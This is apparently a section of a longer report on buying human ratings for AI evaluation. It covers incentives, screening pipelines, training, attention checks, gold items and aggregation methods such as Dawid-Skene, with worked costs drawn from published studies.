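
Requesters can try to improve quality by spending money on better instructions as well as on higher pay. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) tested both in one experiment in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*. They recruited 307 people on Prolific to label 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not for wheelchair users.

One third of the raters received a "standard", which required only that wheelchair users be able to enter without help. Another third received rules: no steps, a doorstep of at most 2 cm, and a handrail on any ramp. The rest received incomplete rules, without the 2 cm limit or the handrail. Half of each group could also earn £3 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct.

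| | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | not significantly different from full rules |
| Full rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| No bonus, all instructions | 78.2% | 2.47 |
| Bonus, all instructions | 80.1% | 3.14 |

Full rules raised accuracy by 10.7 percentage points over the standard, a relative gain of 14%. The bonus raised it by 1.9 points, or 2.4%, which Laux and colleagues give as 3% in their introduction. The group with both the full rules and the bonus was the most accurate, at 86.7% in the results section but 87.5% in the abstract. It took 3.4 seconds per image, 32% longer than the fastest group, which had neither.

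On these figures, rules were better value than the bonus. They added 15% to the time per image, while the bonus added 27% and also cost extra money. Laux and colleagues didn't count the cost of writing the rules, but a requester pays that only once. Raters given the rules were also more likely to say the instructions had helped a lot (56%, compared with 43% of those given the standard).

The comparison favours rules, however, because the researchers used the same rules to decide which labels were correct. A rater who had only the standard couldn't know that a ramp without a handrail counted as a barrier. Laux and colleagues reply that raters with the full rules still made mistakes, that the rules came from German building codes, and that accessibility is a subject on which uniform answers are desirable. That defence is fair for building entrances, but the 14% mostly measures how well instructions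 convey the requester's definition, and is little evidence of whether the definition is right. For ratings of model outputs, detailed rules would help raters check whether an answer breaks a published policy. They could do harm if the requester wants to know what users prefer, because raters would report the requester's taste instead of their own.

The bonus made a significant difference only among raters with the full rules. This fits the idea of effort-responsive tasks, since trying harder helps little if a rater doesn't know what counts as correct. Extra time was also associated with a larger gain in accuracy under the full rules than under the other instructions.

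The £3 bonus also rewarded accuracy imprecisely. With only ten labels checked, a rater who is right 75% of the time has a 53% chance of earning it, and one who is right 85% of the time has an 82% chance. Raising accuracy from 75% to 85% is therefore worth about 88p on average. It is unclear how this compares with normal pay, because the paper gives the base pay both as £4.50 for the study and as £4.50 an hour. The task took less than five minutes on average, so at the hourly rate the base pay would be about 35p.

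### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal pays an agent for effort that the principal can't observe. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to people who compare pairs of model answers to produce training data. The same problem arises when the comparisons are used to evaluate a model.

In the model, a rater judges a share η of the items carefully and picks one of the two answers at random on the rest. The company sees the choices but not η. It also has no answer key, because careful people can disagree about which answer is better. If the public splits evenly between two answers, the company can't tell a careful rater's choice from a random one.

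The company could check a rater by having an expert judge some of the same items. The expected rate of agreement between them is (1 + cη) / 2, where η is the share of items the rater judges carefully and c measures how strongly both lean towards the same answers. Suppose rater and expert each have a 70% chance of preferring the better-liked answer in every pair. Then c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. On average, a fully careful rater will agree with the expert on 58% of items, and one who flips a coin on a fifth of them will agree on 56.4%. Detecting such a small difference takes a very large sample. On three of the four real preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 checked items per rater. A company that can pay experts to check that many items could pay them to do the rating instead.

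Liu and colleagues propose showing some items to the same rater twice. If a careful rater gives the same answer 95% of the time, the rater who flips a coin on a fifth of the items will do so 86% of the time, a gap of nine points instead of 1.6. In this example, one repeated item provides as much information about the second rater's effort, by the paper's measure, as about 65 expert checks.

This advantage depends on careless raters answering at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer, or pastes both answers into a chatbot, may be highly consistent without reading anything. A rater who recognises a repeated item can also give the same answer again. Checking self-consistency can therefore catch erratic raters but not those who follow a lazy rule, and a bonus tied to self-consistency would reward following one.

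Liu and colleagues then compare two ways to base pay on the checks, a bonus for passing a threshold and pay that rises in proportion to the measured consistency. They calculate how far each falls short of the ideal case in which the company can see effort directly. With n checked items, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for proportional pay. To halve the shortfall, the company needs twice as many checks with proportional pay and nearly four times as many with the bonus.

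The bonus does worse because, as the test becomes more precise, raters can reduce their effort until their work is only just safely above the threshold. The result also depends on raters disliking risk, which means the company has to compensate them for the luck in which items it checks. If raters cared only about average pay, the shortfall would disappear under proportional pay. These results come from theory and simulation, and Liu and colleagues didn't test them with paid raters.

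A companion paper, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), does include an experiment on real model outputs. It ties the bonus to gold items, which its theory implies should have clear answers and look like the rest, so that raters can't save their effort for them. The paper also gives a reason to keep the pass/fail bonus despite its slower improvement: a threshold gives the company clearer control over how much effort raters choose.

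In the experiment, 90 raters on Prolific each judged nine pairs of answers to risky prompts and picked the safer answer. Raters got a bonus worth half their base pay if they passed a check on two of the nine pairs. For 45 raters, these two pairs were ordinary-looking gold items. For the other 45, the same two pairs contained an instruction such as "please select Response 2". Among raters with the ordinary-looking items, those who passed were right on 92.2% of the remaining seven pairs, and those who failed were right on 81.1%. Among raters who saw the instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

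The ordinary-looking gold items separated good raters from poor ones somewhat better, by 11 points instead of seven. But one answer out of seven is worth 14 points, so the two methods differed by only about a quarter of an answer per person. Both groups had the same bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. A direct test would randomly assign raters to different pay for judging the same model outputs.

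### Long model outputs

A bonus could plausibly improve the parts of judging a long answer that depend on effort, such as reading to the end, opening a cited source or running a piece of code, which are much like proofreading. It is less likely to help a rater without medical training spot a wrong drug dose, which is closer to transcribing an accent the listener can't follow. Extra effort also can't identify a better answer when the two are about equally good.

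Longer answers also increase the reward for skimming. At $1.50 per comparison, a rater who takes the expected six minutes earns $15 an hour, while one who skims both answers in three minutes earns $30. The time saved is worth $0.75 per comparison at the intended wage. A bonus of 15 cents is too small to offset that unless raters also fear rejection or the loss of future work. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush but doesn't reward careful work.

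The bonus also has to depend on something the requester can measure. Liu and colleagues chose gold items for which a model trained to predict human preferences had more than 99.99% confidence. These easy items show whether a rater is reading at all, but a bonus tied to them doesn't reward raters for checking a long response for subtle errors. To reward closer reading, the requester would need gold items whose errors take some work to find but are beyond dispute once found.

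Ho and colleagues suggest running a cheap, small pilot at flat pay to decide whether a bonus is worth trying. The requester compares the time each person spends with the quality of their work. For model outputs, the pilot needs enough of these harder gold items to measure accuracy. If people who take longer are no more accurate, the money is probably better spent on clearer instructions or different raters.

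## Choosing and training raters

A requester who wants better raters can select them with tests, train them, or do both. Testing and training cost money before anyone rates a real item, and whether the expense is worthwhile depends on how much better the accepted raters are and how long they stay.

### From 200 candidates to 12 raters

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, built a screening pipeline on MTurk to find people who could judge summaries. They first used the platform's filters to limit candidates to people in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

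Some evidence supports the last of these filters. In *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, Kummerfeld (2021) gave two labelling tasks to groups of about 15 workers with different track records. Workers with approval rates below 99% did poorly on both. The number of past tasks mattered less, and Kummerfeld concluded that requesters could require 2,500 instead of the common 5,000. High thresholds are hard on workers. The median time that workers on forums reported taking to reach 5,000 tasks was 2.25 months, much of it spent on badly paid work.

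Candidates who passed the filters took a qualification test. They read definitions and examples of six qualities, including grammar, faithfulness to the article and coverage of its most important points, and restated the instructions in their own words. They then answered yes or no on each quality for three summaries, and Zhang and colleagues compared the answers with their own. The last document contained an attention check, an instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. Only candidates who passed this check and made at most one mistake elsewhere could continue.

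The final stage was an endurance task of about an hour. Candidates scored 40 summaries from 1 to 10 on how well they captured the important points. The only requirement for acceptance was finishing the task.

| Stage | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Took the qualification test | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake | 26 |
| Started the endurance task | 19 |
| Finished the endurance task | 12 |

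The pipeline cost $514, or $42.80 per accepted rater. The qualification test cost $280 and the endurance task cost $234. The $234 is based on full pay for all 26 people who qualified, although seven never started the task and seven quit partway. If Zhang and colleagues paid only for finished batches, the total was closer to $419, or $35 per accepted rater.

The test was cheap mainly because it paid so little. Each candidate received $1, or $2 an hour according to the paper's cost table, although Zhang and colleagues say that all their experiments met fair-wage standards. At the $7.50 an hour listed for the endurance task, the 200 tests would have cost $1,050 with fees, or $107 for each accepted rater. Other requesters have paid better for this stage. *Controlled Text Reduction* (2022), a labelling project, paid for all its qualification rounds and added $4 for watching a 20-minute training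 video, or $12 an hour. Of the 15 people who began its training, 11 completed it.

### Selecting for agreement

Excluding just the 62 people who failed the attention check raised average alpha across the four rounds of the qualification test from 0.25 to 0.41. Most of them had probably answered without reading, so removing them was likely to raise agreement.

On the endurance task, the 12 accepted raters reached an alpha of 0.396, compared with 0.201 for three researchers who did the same work. The comparison is small and the question is subjective. One of the 12 regularly submitted scores in less time than it takes to read the article, and removing that rater raised alpha to 0.454. The endurance task couldn't be used to screen out such raters because it tested only whether people finished.

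Zhang and colleagues then gave the accepted raters a different task, scoring how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Eight of the 12 finished it, with an alpha of 0.534. A separate group of 276 workers who had passed only the platform filters had an alpha of 0.080, so the filters alone were far from enough for this task.

Two other approaches also raised agreement. One was to let everyone work, then use a statistical method to discard the raters who seemed least competent. This raised alpha to 0.380 but left an average of 2.4 of the original 20 raters per task. The other was to recruit through CloudResearch, a service that helps researchers find reliable workers, which gave an alpha of 0.513. Zhang and colleagues put the cost per remaining rater at $175 for discarding, $31 for CloudResearch and $27 for their own pipeline. But the $27 appears to leave out the screening.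 Adding the $514 for screening, divided among the eight raters who finished, brings it to about $91, which makes CloudResearch the better buy for a single job.

The accepted raters agreed well with each other, but their agreement with experts was disappointing. On 50 questions from the same job, the correlation between their scores and expert judgments was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. Zhang and colleagues rightly say that this interval is too wide to support a conclusion. The individual scores in their appendix suggest a weak relationship, since the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the raters' and experts' medians is about 0.33.

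For example, raters had to say whether everything in a candidate summary could also be found in a reference summary. The reference was about a chief executive who rarely speaks in public, and the candidate read "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." Experts scored it 1 out of 5, but the median score was 5 among both the accepted raters and those from CloudResearch. The two pools were recruited separately but made the same mistake, so comparing them would not have exposed it.

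Agreement can therefore identify raters who aren't reading, but it is a poor way to choose among the rest. The qualification test did check candidates' answers against a key, but it covered only three summaries and asked different questions from the later job. A better test would use items from the real task whose answers are beyond dispute.

### Short lessons, feedback and experience

Can training correct such misunderstandings? In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tried to teach crowd raters to tell human writing from the output of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. This task has a right answer, so the effect of training is easy to measure, though it differs from judging which text is better. Untrained raters were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. Clark and colleagues then recruited new raters for three kinds of training, with 130 people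 for each combination of training and text type (stories, news and recipes). Each rater judged five texts.

| Training | Pay per rater | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.25 | 50% |
| Written advice on what to look for | $1.25 | 52% |
| Three practice texts, with answers explained | $1.75 | 55% |
| Three practice pairs, with answers explained | $2.25 | 53% |

Only the practice texts made a significant difference to accuracy overall, and the difference was not significant within any single text type. They also shifted raters' attention towards content. In samples of the raters' explanations, the share of comments about content rather than style or grammar doubled from 25% to 50%, but accuracy rose only slightly. Agreement between raters stayed very low, with alpha never above 0.11, and the group that reached 0.11 was right exactly half the time.

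The practice texts raised pay by 40% for a gain of five percentage points. Because each rater judged only five texts, the practice added ten cents to the cost of each rating. It would have added half a cent if each rater had judged 100.

Feedback throughout the work seems to teach raters more. In Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, 254 Czech speakers saw 17 pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Those who learned the right answer after every pair averaged 65.1% correct, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't, and they improved as they went on. Without feedback, people were wrong more than half the time when they felt most certain. The two studies differ in language, model and format, so their results aren't directly comparable. But a requester could easily copy the method by using gold items as practice and showing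 raters the answers.

Relevant experience mattered far more than either kind of training in Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 56.7% of AI-generated articles and wrongly flagged 51.7% of human ones. Five people who often did caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 4%, without any training. Russell and colleagues found one such person among their first five recruits, then looked for others with a similar background. Nine people is a tiny sample, but asking candidates about their experience costs almost nothing.

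A well-chosen rater can become unsuitable when the model changes. One of the five frequent users detected 86.7% of the articles by GPT-4o but only 16.7% of those by a newer model, o1-pro, and none of the o1-pro articles written to evade detection. Requesters who keep the same raters should retest them on each new model's outputs.

### Raters who mark errors or apply a rubric

Finding factual errors is slower work, and few crowd workers will do it well. In the error-marking protocol mentioned earlier, from *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020), raters marked mistakes in computer-written basketball reports and supplied a correction for each. At first, some MTurk workers submitted poor work or none. Thomson and Reiter had more success after they limited the job to workers with Amazon's "Masters" status and a US bachelor's degree,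 and paid about $20 an hour.

Candidates also had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a sample text. Of the 18 who took this test, ten made no effort, four tried and failed, and one passed but didn't take the job. The remaining three marked all 21 reports, at $8 each plus fees, and found 418 errors. Using five raters instead of three had made little difference in earlier trials.

The raters' agreement on the type of error was high, with a kappa of 0.79, but Thomson and Reiter calculated it after correcting marks that broke their guidelines. Even then, all three raters had marked the same error in the same way in only 57% of cases. Most of the remaining disagreements came from a rater missing an error. This is a good reason to use several raters even when they have passed a demanding test, and to include in the cost the half hour per text that the researchers spent on corrections.

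Longer training with personal feedback has produced good results on a labelling task. In *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation*, Roit, Klein and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers write questions and answers about each verb in a sentence to record who did what to whom. They picked promising workers from an open trial round, gave them short guidelines and two practice rounds, and emailed each person about their mistakes. This took two paid hours per worker and half an hour of a trainer's time. They kept 11 of the 30 people they trained.

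The resulting labels covered 95.5% of the roles in an expert set, compared with 70.5% for an earlier crowdsourced dataset, and were just as precise. Labelling cost 54 cents per verb, compared with 51 for the earlier dataset, though the 54 cents seems to leave out the cost of training. Roit and colleagues also changed the process by having two people label each verb independently and a third merge their answers, so the improvement can't be attributed to training alone.

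A rubric and a short training session don't guarantee that raters will agree on questions that call for judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) used 15 raters to score language models' answers to 90 questions about Korean culture and society. Five had co-written the paper, and ten were experts hired at $10 an hour. Each had 30 minutes of training, a scoring rubric and a sample answer that deserved 5 out of 5, and had to justify every score.

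Two raters judged each answer. They gave identical scores 52.2% of the time and came within one point of each other 82.9% of the time, compared with 20% and 52% for two people choosing scores at random. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show how much the training helped. Agreement was highest on the worst answers and fell towards the top of the scale, so raters like these could identify a bad model more reliably than they could choose between two good ones.

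Son and colleagues averaged scores that were one point apart and excluded answers with larger gaps. Discarding 17% of paid ratings raises the cost of each usable one by about a fifth. It also removes the answers raters disagree on most, which may include the ones a developer most needs to understand.

### When screening pays for itself

In the cost formula, screening and training add S / n to the cost of each rating, where S is the cost per accepted rater and n is the number of usable ratings that person gives. In Zhang and colleagues' later job, eight raters finished, giving 240 scores each. Screening cost $514, or 27 cents for each of the 1,920 scores, while the job itself cost only 11 cents per score. Screening would have become a minor expense only if the same raters had done several more jobs.

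The table shows how quickly the added cost falls. In the second row, candidates earn $7.50 an hour for the qualification test. The third row is based on the hours and pass rate from Roit and colleagues, and on assumed costs of $15 an hour for trainees, a 40% platform fee and $40 an hour for the trainer.

| Screening | Cost per accepted rater | Added per rating, 20 ratings each | 100 ratings each | 500 ratings each |
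|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's pipeline | $43 | $2.14 | $0.43 | $0.09 |
| The same pipeline with better pay | $107 | $5.35 | $1.07 | $0.21 |
| Two hours' training with feedback | $169 | $8.45 | $1.69 | $0.34 |

To find the break-even point, the requester also needs to know how many unscreened ratings one screened rating can replace. If model B is better on 60% of items, unscreened raters who pick the better answer 70% of the time will prefer B in 54% of their ratings, and screened raters who are right 80% of the time will prefer it in 56%. The measured margin over an even split is therefore 0.04 for the first group and 0.06 for the second. The number of ratings needed to distinguish a margin from chance grows with the inverse square of the margin, so one screened rating is worth (0.06 / 0.04)² = 2.25 unscreened ones, if each rating covers a different item.

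If an unscreened rating costs c and a screened one is worth v of them, screening pays for itself once

n > S / [c × (v − 1)]

In the earlier example of a six-minute comparison, a usable rating costs $2.59 before screening. If accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, Zhang's pipeline would pay for itself after about 13 ratings per rater, the better-paid version after 33 and the two-hour training after 52. If accuracy rose only to 75%, these figures would be 29, 73 and 116. For the 30-second task, where a rating costs 17 cents before screening, even the cheapest pipeline would take about 200 ratings per rater to pay for itself with a gain from 70% to 80%.

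Screening can also save money by reducing discards. Of the candidates who took Zhang's attention check, 31% failed. If a requester who skipped screening had to discard that share of ratings instead of 10%, each usable comparison would cost $3.38 rather than $2.59. On that saving alone, the $43 pipeline would break even after about 55 ratings.

These calculations assume that raters stay and keep working as well as they did on the test. Four of Zhang's 12 accepted raters didn't finish the next job within a week. Over longer periods, a surprisingly large share of a pool can remain available. *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation* (2024) describes a labelling project that invited 199 screened workers back after three years, and 91 took part again.

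### The price of a narrow pool

The cheapest way to use screened raters is to give a lot of work to very few people, but those people may have a lot in common. Thomson and Reiter's three raters were all men between 30 and 60 who played or watched basketball. Their similarity hardly matters for checking how many points a player scored, and knowing the sport probably helped, but it would matter a great deal if they were judging which report readers enjoy more.

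Collecting more ratings from each person can't make up for having too few raters. Suppose people differ in how often they prefer model B, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Even if each rater judges thousands of items, the average of three randomly chosen people will typically differ from the population average by about 6 points. With 12 people the typical error is about 3 points, and with 199 it is less than 1.

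A test can make this worse by selecting people who share the requester's taste. Zhang's candidates had to match the researchers' answers on grammar, faithfulness and which points in an article were most important. Unlike most questions of grammar and faithfulness, the question of importance often has no right answer, so someone with a defensible but different view could fail. Kummerfeld makes a similar point about subjective tasks, and suggests that a requester with a large enough sample could weight the responses to make them more representative.

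Spreading the same work over more raters raises the cost of screening. With Zhang's pipeline, screening costs $428 for ten raters who give 100 ratings each, and $2,142 for 50 raters who give 20 each. The extra $1,714 is about two thirds of the cost of the 1,000 six-minute comparisons themselves. It would probably be wasted on checking facts. For measuring what users prefer, it is cheaper to use an easier test that excludes careless people but few others. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) accepted anyone who got at least half the answers right on a recruitment task about how sentences relate to each other. For one version of the task, this left a pool of 199 people, enough to have ten raters judge every item without using the same ten each time.

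## Checking quality while the work runs

Raters who passed a qualification test can still rush, lose interest or hand the work to a chatbot, so requesters also build checks into the work. The table shows what each check costs for the earlier six-minute comparison, at $15 an hour plus a 40% fee.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention check inside an item | People who don't read | People who read but judge badly | About 9 cents for 15 seconds |
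| Gold item | Inaccurate raters | Errors unlike those in the gold items | $2.10 each |
| Repeated item | Erratic raters | Raters who follow a lazy rule | $2.10 each |
| Overlap between raters | Raters who differ from the rest | Mistakes that raters share | Nothing extra if the requester wants several ratings per item anyway |
| Timing log | People who finish too fast to have read | Slow but careless work | Some programming |

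### Attention checks and timing logs

An attention check works best where a careless rater would miss it. In *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* (2023), raters used sliders to score videos of computer-generated gestures. In some videos, a message telling the rater to set the slider to a particular number appeared only after a few seconds, so people who judged a video by its opening were unlikely to see it. For a long chatbot answer, the equivalent would be an instruction near the end. The researchers removed and did not pay raters who failed two checks, because Prolific didn't allow requesters to reject someone for failing only one.

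Raters can also learn to recognise checks that look different from the real items. *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?* (2021) used checks in the same format as the real questions, and each check appeared in only one phase of the work.

The share of raters who fail attention checks varies widely. In *The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025), only 5 of 151 people who rated the empathy of language models' replies failed one. In a pilot for *RoFT* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2020), 200 MTurk workers read news articles one sentence at a time and tried to spot where a language model had taken over from the human author. In one item out of ten, the text told them to answer "human-written" at every step, and about a quarter of the workers failed this check.

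Dugan and colleagues removed everyone who failed, which cut the data from 3,244 ratings to 1,848, or 1.76 collected for every one kept. Removing a quarter of the workers eliminated 43% of the ratings, so the workers who failed had probably submitted more ratings on average than those who passed.

The filtering hardly changed agreement. Pairs of raters chose the same sentence 18.3% of the time before it and 18.6% afterwards. By contrast, the attention check in the MTurk screening pipeline described earlier raised agreement considerably. The *RoFT* task may have been too hard, since even the workers who passed found the exact sentence only 15.8% of the time. Someone could also have passed the check by pressing "human-written" every time without reading. A better check requires an answer that careless people are unlikely to give by habit.

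Timing logs record how long a rater spends on each item. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) used a standard setting on the platform CrowdFlower to remove anyone who spent less than 20 seconds on a page of a writing task. For rating tasks, the requester can base the limit on reading time. At 240 words a minute, two 300-word answers take two and a half minutes to read, so a rater who chooses after 30 seconds hasn't read both in full. One fast choice proves little, because an answer can be obviously bad from its first line, but a low median over many items is a warning sign. A long time proves even less, since the rater may have left the page open and done something else.

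### What ten gold items can show

Gold items measure accuracy as well as attention. Suppose the requester mixes ten yes/no gold items into the work and keeps raters who get at least eight right. If a rater answers each one correctly with probability p, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

The three terms are the chances of getting exactly eight, nine and ten right. The table compares this pass mark with some alternatives.

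| Pass mark | Guesser (50% accurate) | 65% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 17% pass | 51% pass | 99% pass |
| **8 of 10** | **5% pass** | **26% pass** | **93% pass** |
| 9 of 10 | 1% pass | 9% pass | 74% pass |
| 16 of 20 | 0.6% pass | 12% pass | 96% pass |

Ten gold items remove most guessers, but a quarter of the mediocre raters still pass. A stricter pass mark would exclude more of them, but it would also exclude a quarter of the good raters. Using 20 items improves both results but costs $42 per rater instead of $21.

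The test's effect on the final data depends on who is in the pool. If 10 raters out of 100 guess and are right half the time, 30 are 65% accurate and 60 are 90% accurate, the pool's average accuracy is 78.5%. About 64 will pass the eight-out-of-ten test, with an average accuracy of 86.6%. Roughly one in eight of those who pass will still be guessing or only 65% accurate.

Placing more gold items early also reduces how much the requester spends before being able to assess a rater. If gold items make up 10% of the work, a rater will see ten of them in about 100 tasks, which cost the requester $210. If ten of the first 20 tasks are gold items, the requester can assess the rater after spending $42. Later gold items can be less frequent, but the requester still needs some in case the rater becomes less careful.

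Repeated items cost as much as gold items but don't need an answer key. In the earlier example, a careful rater gave the same answer 95% of the time. About 99% of such raters will repeat their original answer on at least eight of ten repeated items, while only 5% of people who always guess will. Partial guessing is much harder to detect. The rater in that example who flipped a coin on a fifth of the items would pass this test 85% of the time.

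A repeated comparison is more useful if the two answers swap places the second time. A rater who always clicks the left-hand answer will then contradict themselves on every repeat, but would look perfectly consistent if the order stayed the same.

### Raters who passed the test and then got worse

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model to attach confidence levels to its claims. Crowd raters read the model's paragraphs and recorded how much confidence each one expressed in its main answer and whether that answer was correct. To choose the raters, the researchers gave 117 candidates a first test with one question and three model outputs. The 32 who passed took a second test of about an hour, and the researchers hired the best 15.

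During the main work, Band and colleagues compared the raters' labels with those of the language model Claude 2.0. Five raters, a third of the selected group, had a kappa below 0.40 with Claude, even though they had performed perfectly on the hour-long test. The researchers stopped working with them and removed their labels.

Some decline was to be expected, because the researchers chose unambiguous items for the test but picked those for the real task at random. Pay may also have contributed. Raters earned $0.85 per task, based on an estimate of three minutes, but the researchers had needed only about 1.3 minutes. At that speed, a rater would have earned $39 an hour instead of the intended $17, so raters could earn more by hurrying.

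The comparison with Claude can't show what went wrong, because a rater would have looked unreliable for correcting Claude's mistakes and excellent for pasting everything into Claude. Comparing raters with each other wouldn't have shown it either, because only 5% of the samples, about 50 of the 1,008, went to more than one rater. That is roughly seven per person if spread evenly over 15 raters. Gold items throughout the main work would have given more direct evidence about each rater.

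### Majority votes and Dawid-Skene

When several people rate the same item, the simplest way to combine their answers is a majority vote. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three will be right on 34.3% of items and exactly two on another 44.1%, so the majority will be right 78.4% of the time. Using five raters raises this to 83.7%, a gain of about five percentage points, but adds two thirds to the cost.

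A majority vote gives careless raters as much weight as careful ones. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method instead estimates the true answers and each rater's error rates together. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The algorithm starts with provisional answers, such as those from a majority vote. It estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their ratings with these answers, then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

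For example, suppose one rater marks an answer as safe and two mark it as unsafe. The algorithm has estimated that the first rater is 90% accurate and the other two are 60% accurate. If safe and unsafe were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the answer is safe are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

This makes it 80% likely that the answer is safe, although the majority said otherwise.

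The method estimates separate error rates for safe and unsafe answers, which helps when raters differ in strictness. If a strict rater often marks safe answers as unsafe but never does the reverse, that rater's "safe" labels are almost certainly correct. If a rater is reliably wrong, the method can reverse their labels and still use them. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), one contractor said they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Consistently picking the worst response would be informative, but mixing in random choices would make the contractor's ratings much less so.

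These checks require each person to rate enough items that others have also rated. If 5% of answers are unsafe, a rater who judges 100 answers will see about five unsafe ones, which is too few to estimate how often the rater misses them.

### When raters share a mistake

Both methods assume that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that raters are 80% accurate on four fifths of items but only 30% accurate on the rest, where the worse answer is longer and more fluent. Their overall accuracy is still 70%. A majority of three is then right on 76% of items and a majority of five on 79%, compared with 78% and 84% if errors were independent. With more raters, the majority's accuracy levels off at about 80%, because it will almost always be right on the ordinary items and wrong on the misleading ones.

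Chatbots can cause the same problem. Suppose five people rate each item, but two of them copy their answers from the same language model. If the model and the three other people are each right 70% of the time, the majority will be right on 78.4% of items, the same as with three independent raters. If three of the five copy the model, its answer is always the majority answer, and accuracy falls to 70%, the same as with a single rater.

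Dawid-Skene can make this worse by scoring honest raters below those who copy a model. Suppose three raters copy a model that is 70% accurate, while two honest raters are 80% accurate. The three copiers always form the majority, so if the algorithm starts from the majority vote, it will score them as perfectly accurate. The honest raters match them only 62% of the time, so the algorithm will rank the two best raters last. A requester who used these scores to decide whom to dismiss would keep the copiers. Gold items could reveal the error, provided they included questions that the model gets wrong.

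Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested how well such methods identify cheats on a real dataset of 10,461 comparisons between language models' answers. Each comparison had two ratings from ordinary raters and two from experts, all recruited on Prolific. They replaced up to 20% of the raters with simulated ones who copied GPT-4. They also added some who answered at random and some who nearly always gave the most common label.

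Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a real rater above a simulated cheat, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On average, Dawid-Skene scored 0.68 and simple agreement with other raters scored 0.65. In the worst tenth of the trials, both scored about 0.4 or lower, which means they tended to rank the cheats above the real raters. Dawid-Skene did better on three datasets of hateful, offensive or toxic comments, averaging 0.81 to 0.89.

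The researchers' own method has a language model answer the items too, then groups the items by the model's answer. Within each group, it scores raters by how much more often they agree with other people on the same item than on different items. Someone who only copies the model scores close to zero, while honest raters score higher because they notice differences between items that the model's answer doesn't capture.

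This method averaged 0.85 on the preference data and 0.77 or lower in the worst tenth of trials. It is cheap because it needs no extra human ratings. But it works best when the requester uses the same language model as the cheats, and some real raters still scored below the average cheat. The experiment also treated all the original raters as honest, and the cheats were simulated and didn't try to disguise their copying. Zhang, Pang and colleagues note that older methods such as Dawid-Skene often do better with most kinds of careless rater other than copiers.

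### Honest minority views

Removing raters who disagree with the rest can also bias the results even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose 80% of raters prefer short answers and 20% prefer detailed ones, and everyone votes for the kind they prefer on 90% of items. Short answers will then get 74% of the votes. A rater from the majority will agree with a randomly chosen vote 69% of the time and a rater from the minority 31% of the time, while someone who flips a coin will agree 50% of the time.

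In this example, a filter that removes raters below 50% would exclude almost everyone with the minority view and keep about half of the raters who answer at random. Support for short answers would rise from 74% to 90%. Agreement would also rise, so the data would look more reliable while representing the public less well.

Disagreement is weak evidence of carelessness, especially on difficult items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers labelled texts on which language models had agreed very strongly or very weakly. The workers disagreed more on the ambiguous texts, where the models had agreed weakly. They also matched other human raters less closely than the models did, so ambiguity didn't explain all of their disagreement.

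A safer approach is to exclude raters only for failing questions that have right answers, not for their tastes. A comparison task could include gold items in which one answer contradicts itself or ignores the prompt. If a rater passes these items, the requester should keep their other ratings, even if they show an unusual preference for detailed answers.

### How often raters use language models

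Most studies of crowd workers using language models look at written answers, which are easier to investigate. Text may have a recognisable style, and a log can show that someone pasted it, but a click on "answer B" provides neither kind of evidence.

Early estimates of how often crowd workers used language models were high. For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid MTurk workers $1 each to summarise medical abstracts. A classifier trained on human and ChatGPT summaries flagged between 33% and 46% of the 46 results as machine-written, depending on how cautious the threshold was. A month later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) used the same task on Prolific and estimated that about a third of 168 summaries came from language models. Summarising a technical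 text is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so these figures are weak evidence about other tasks.

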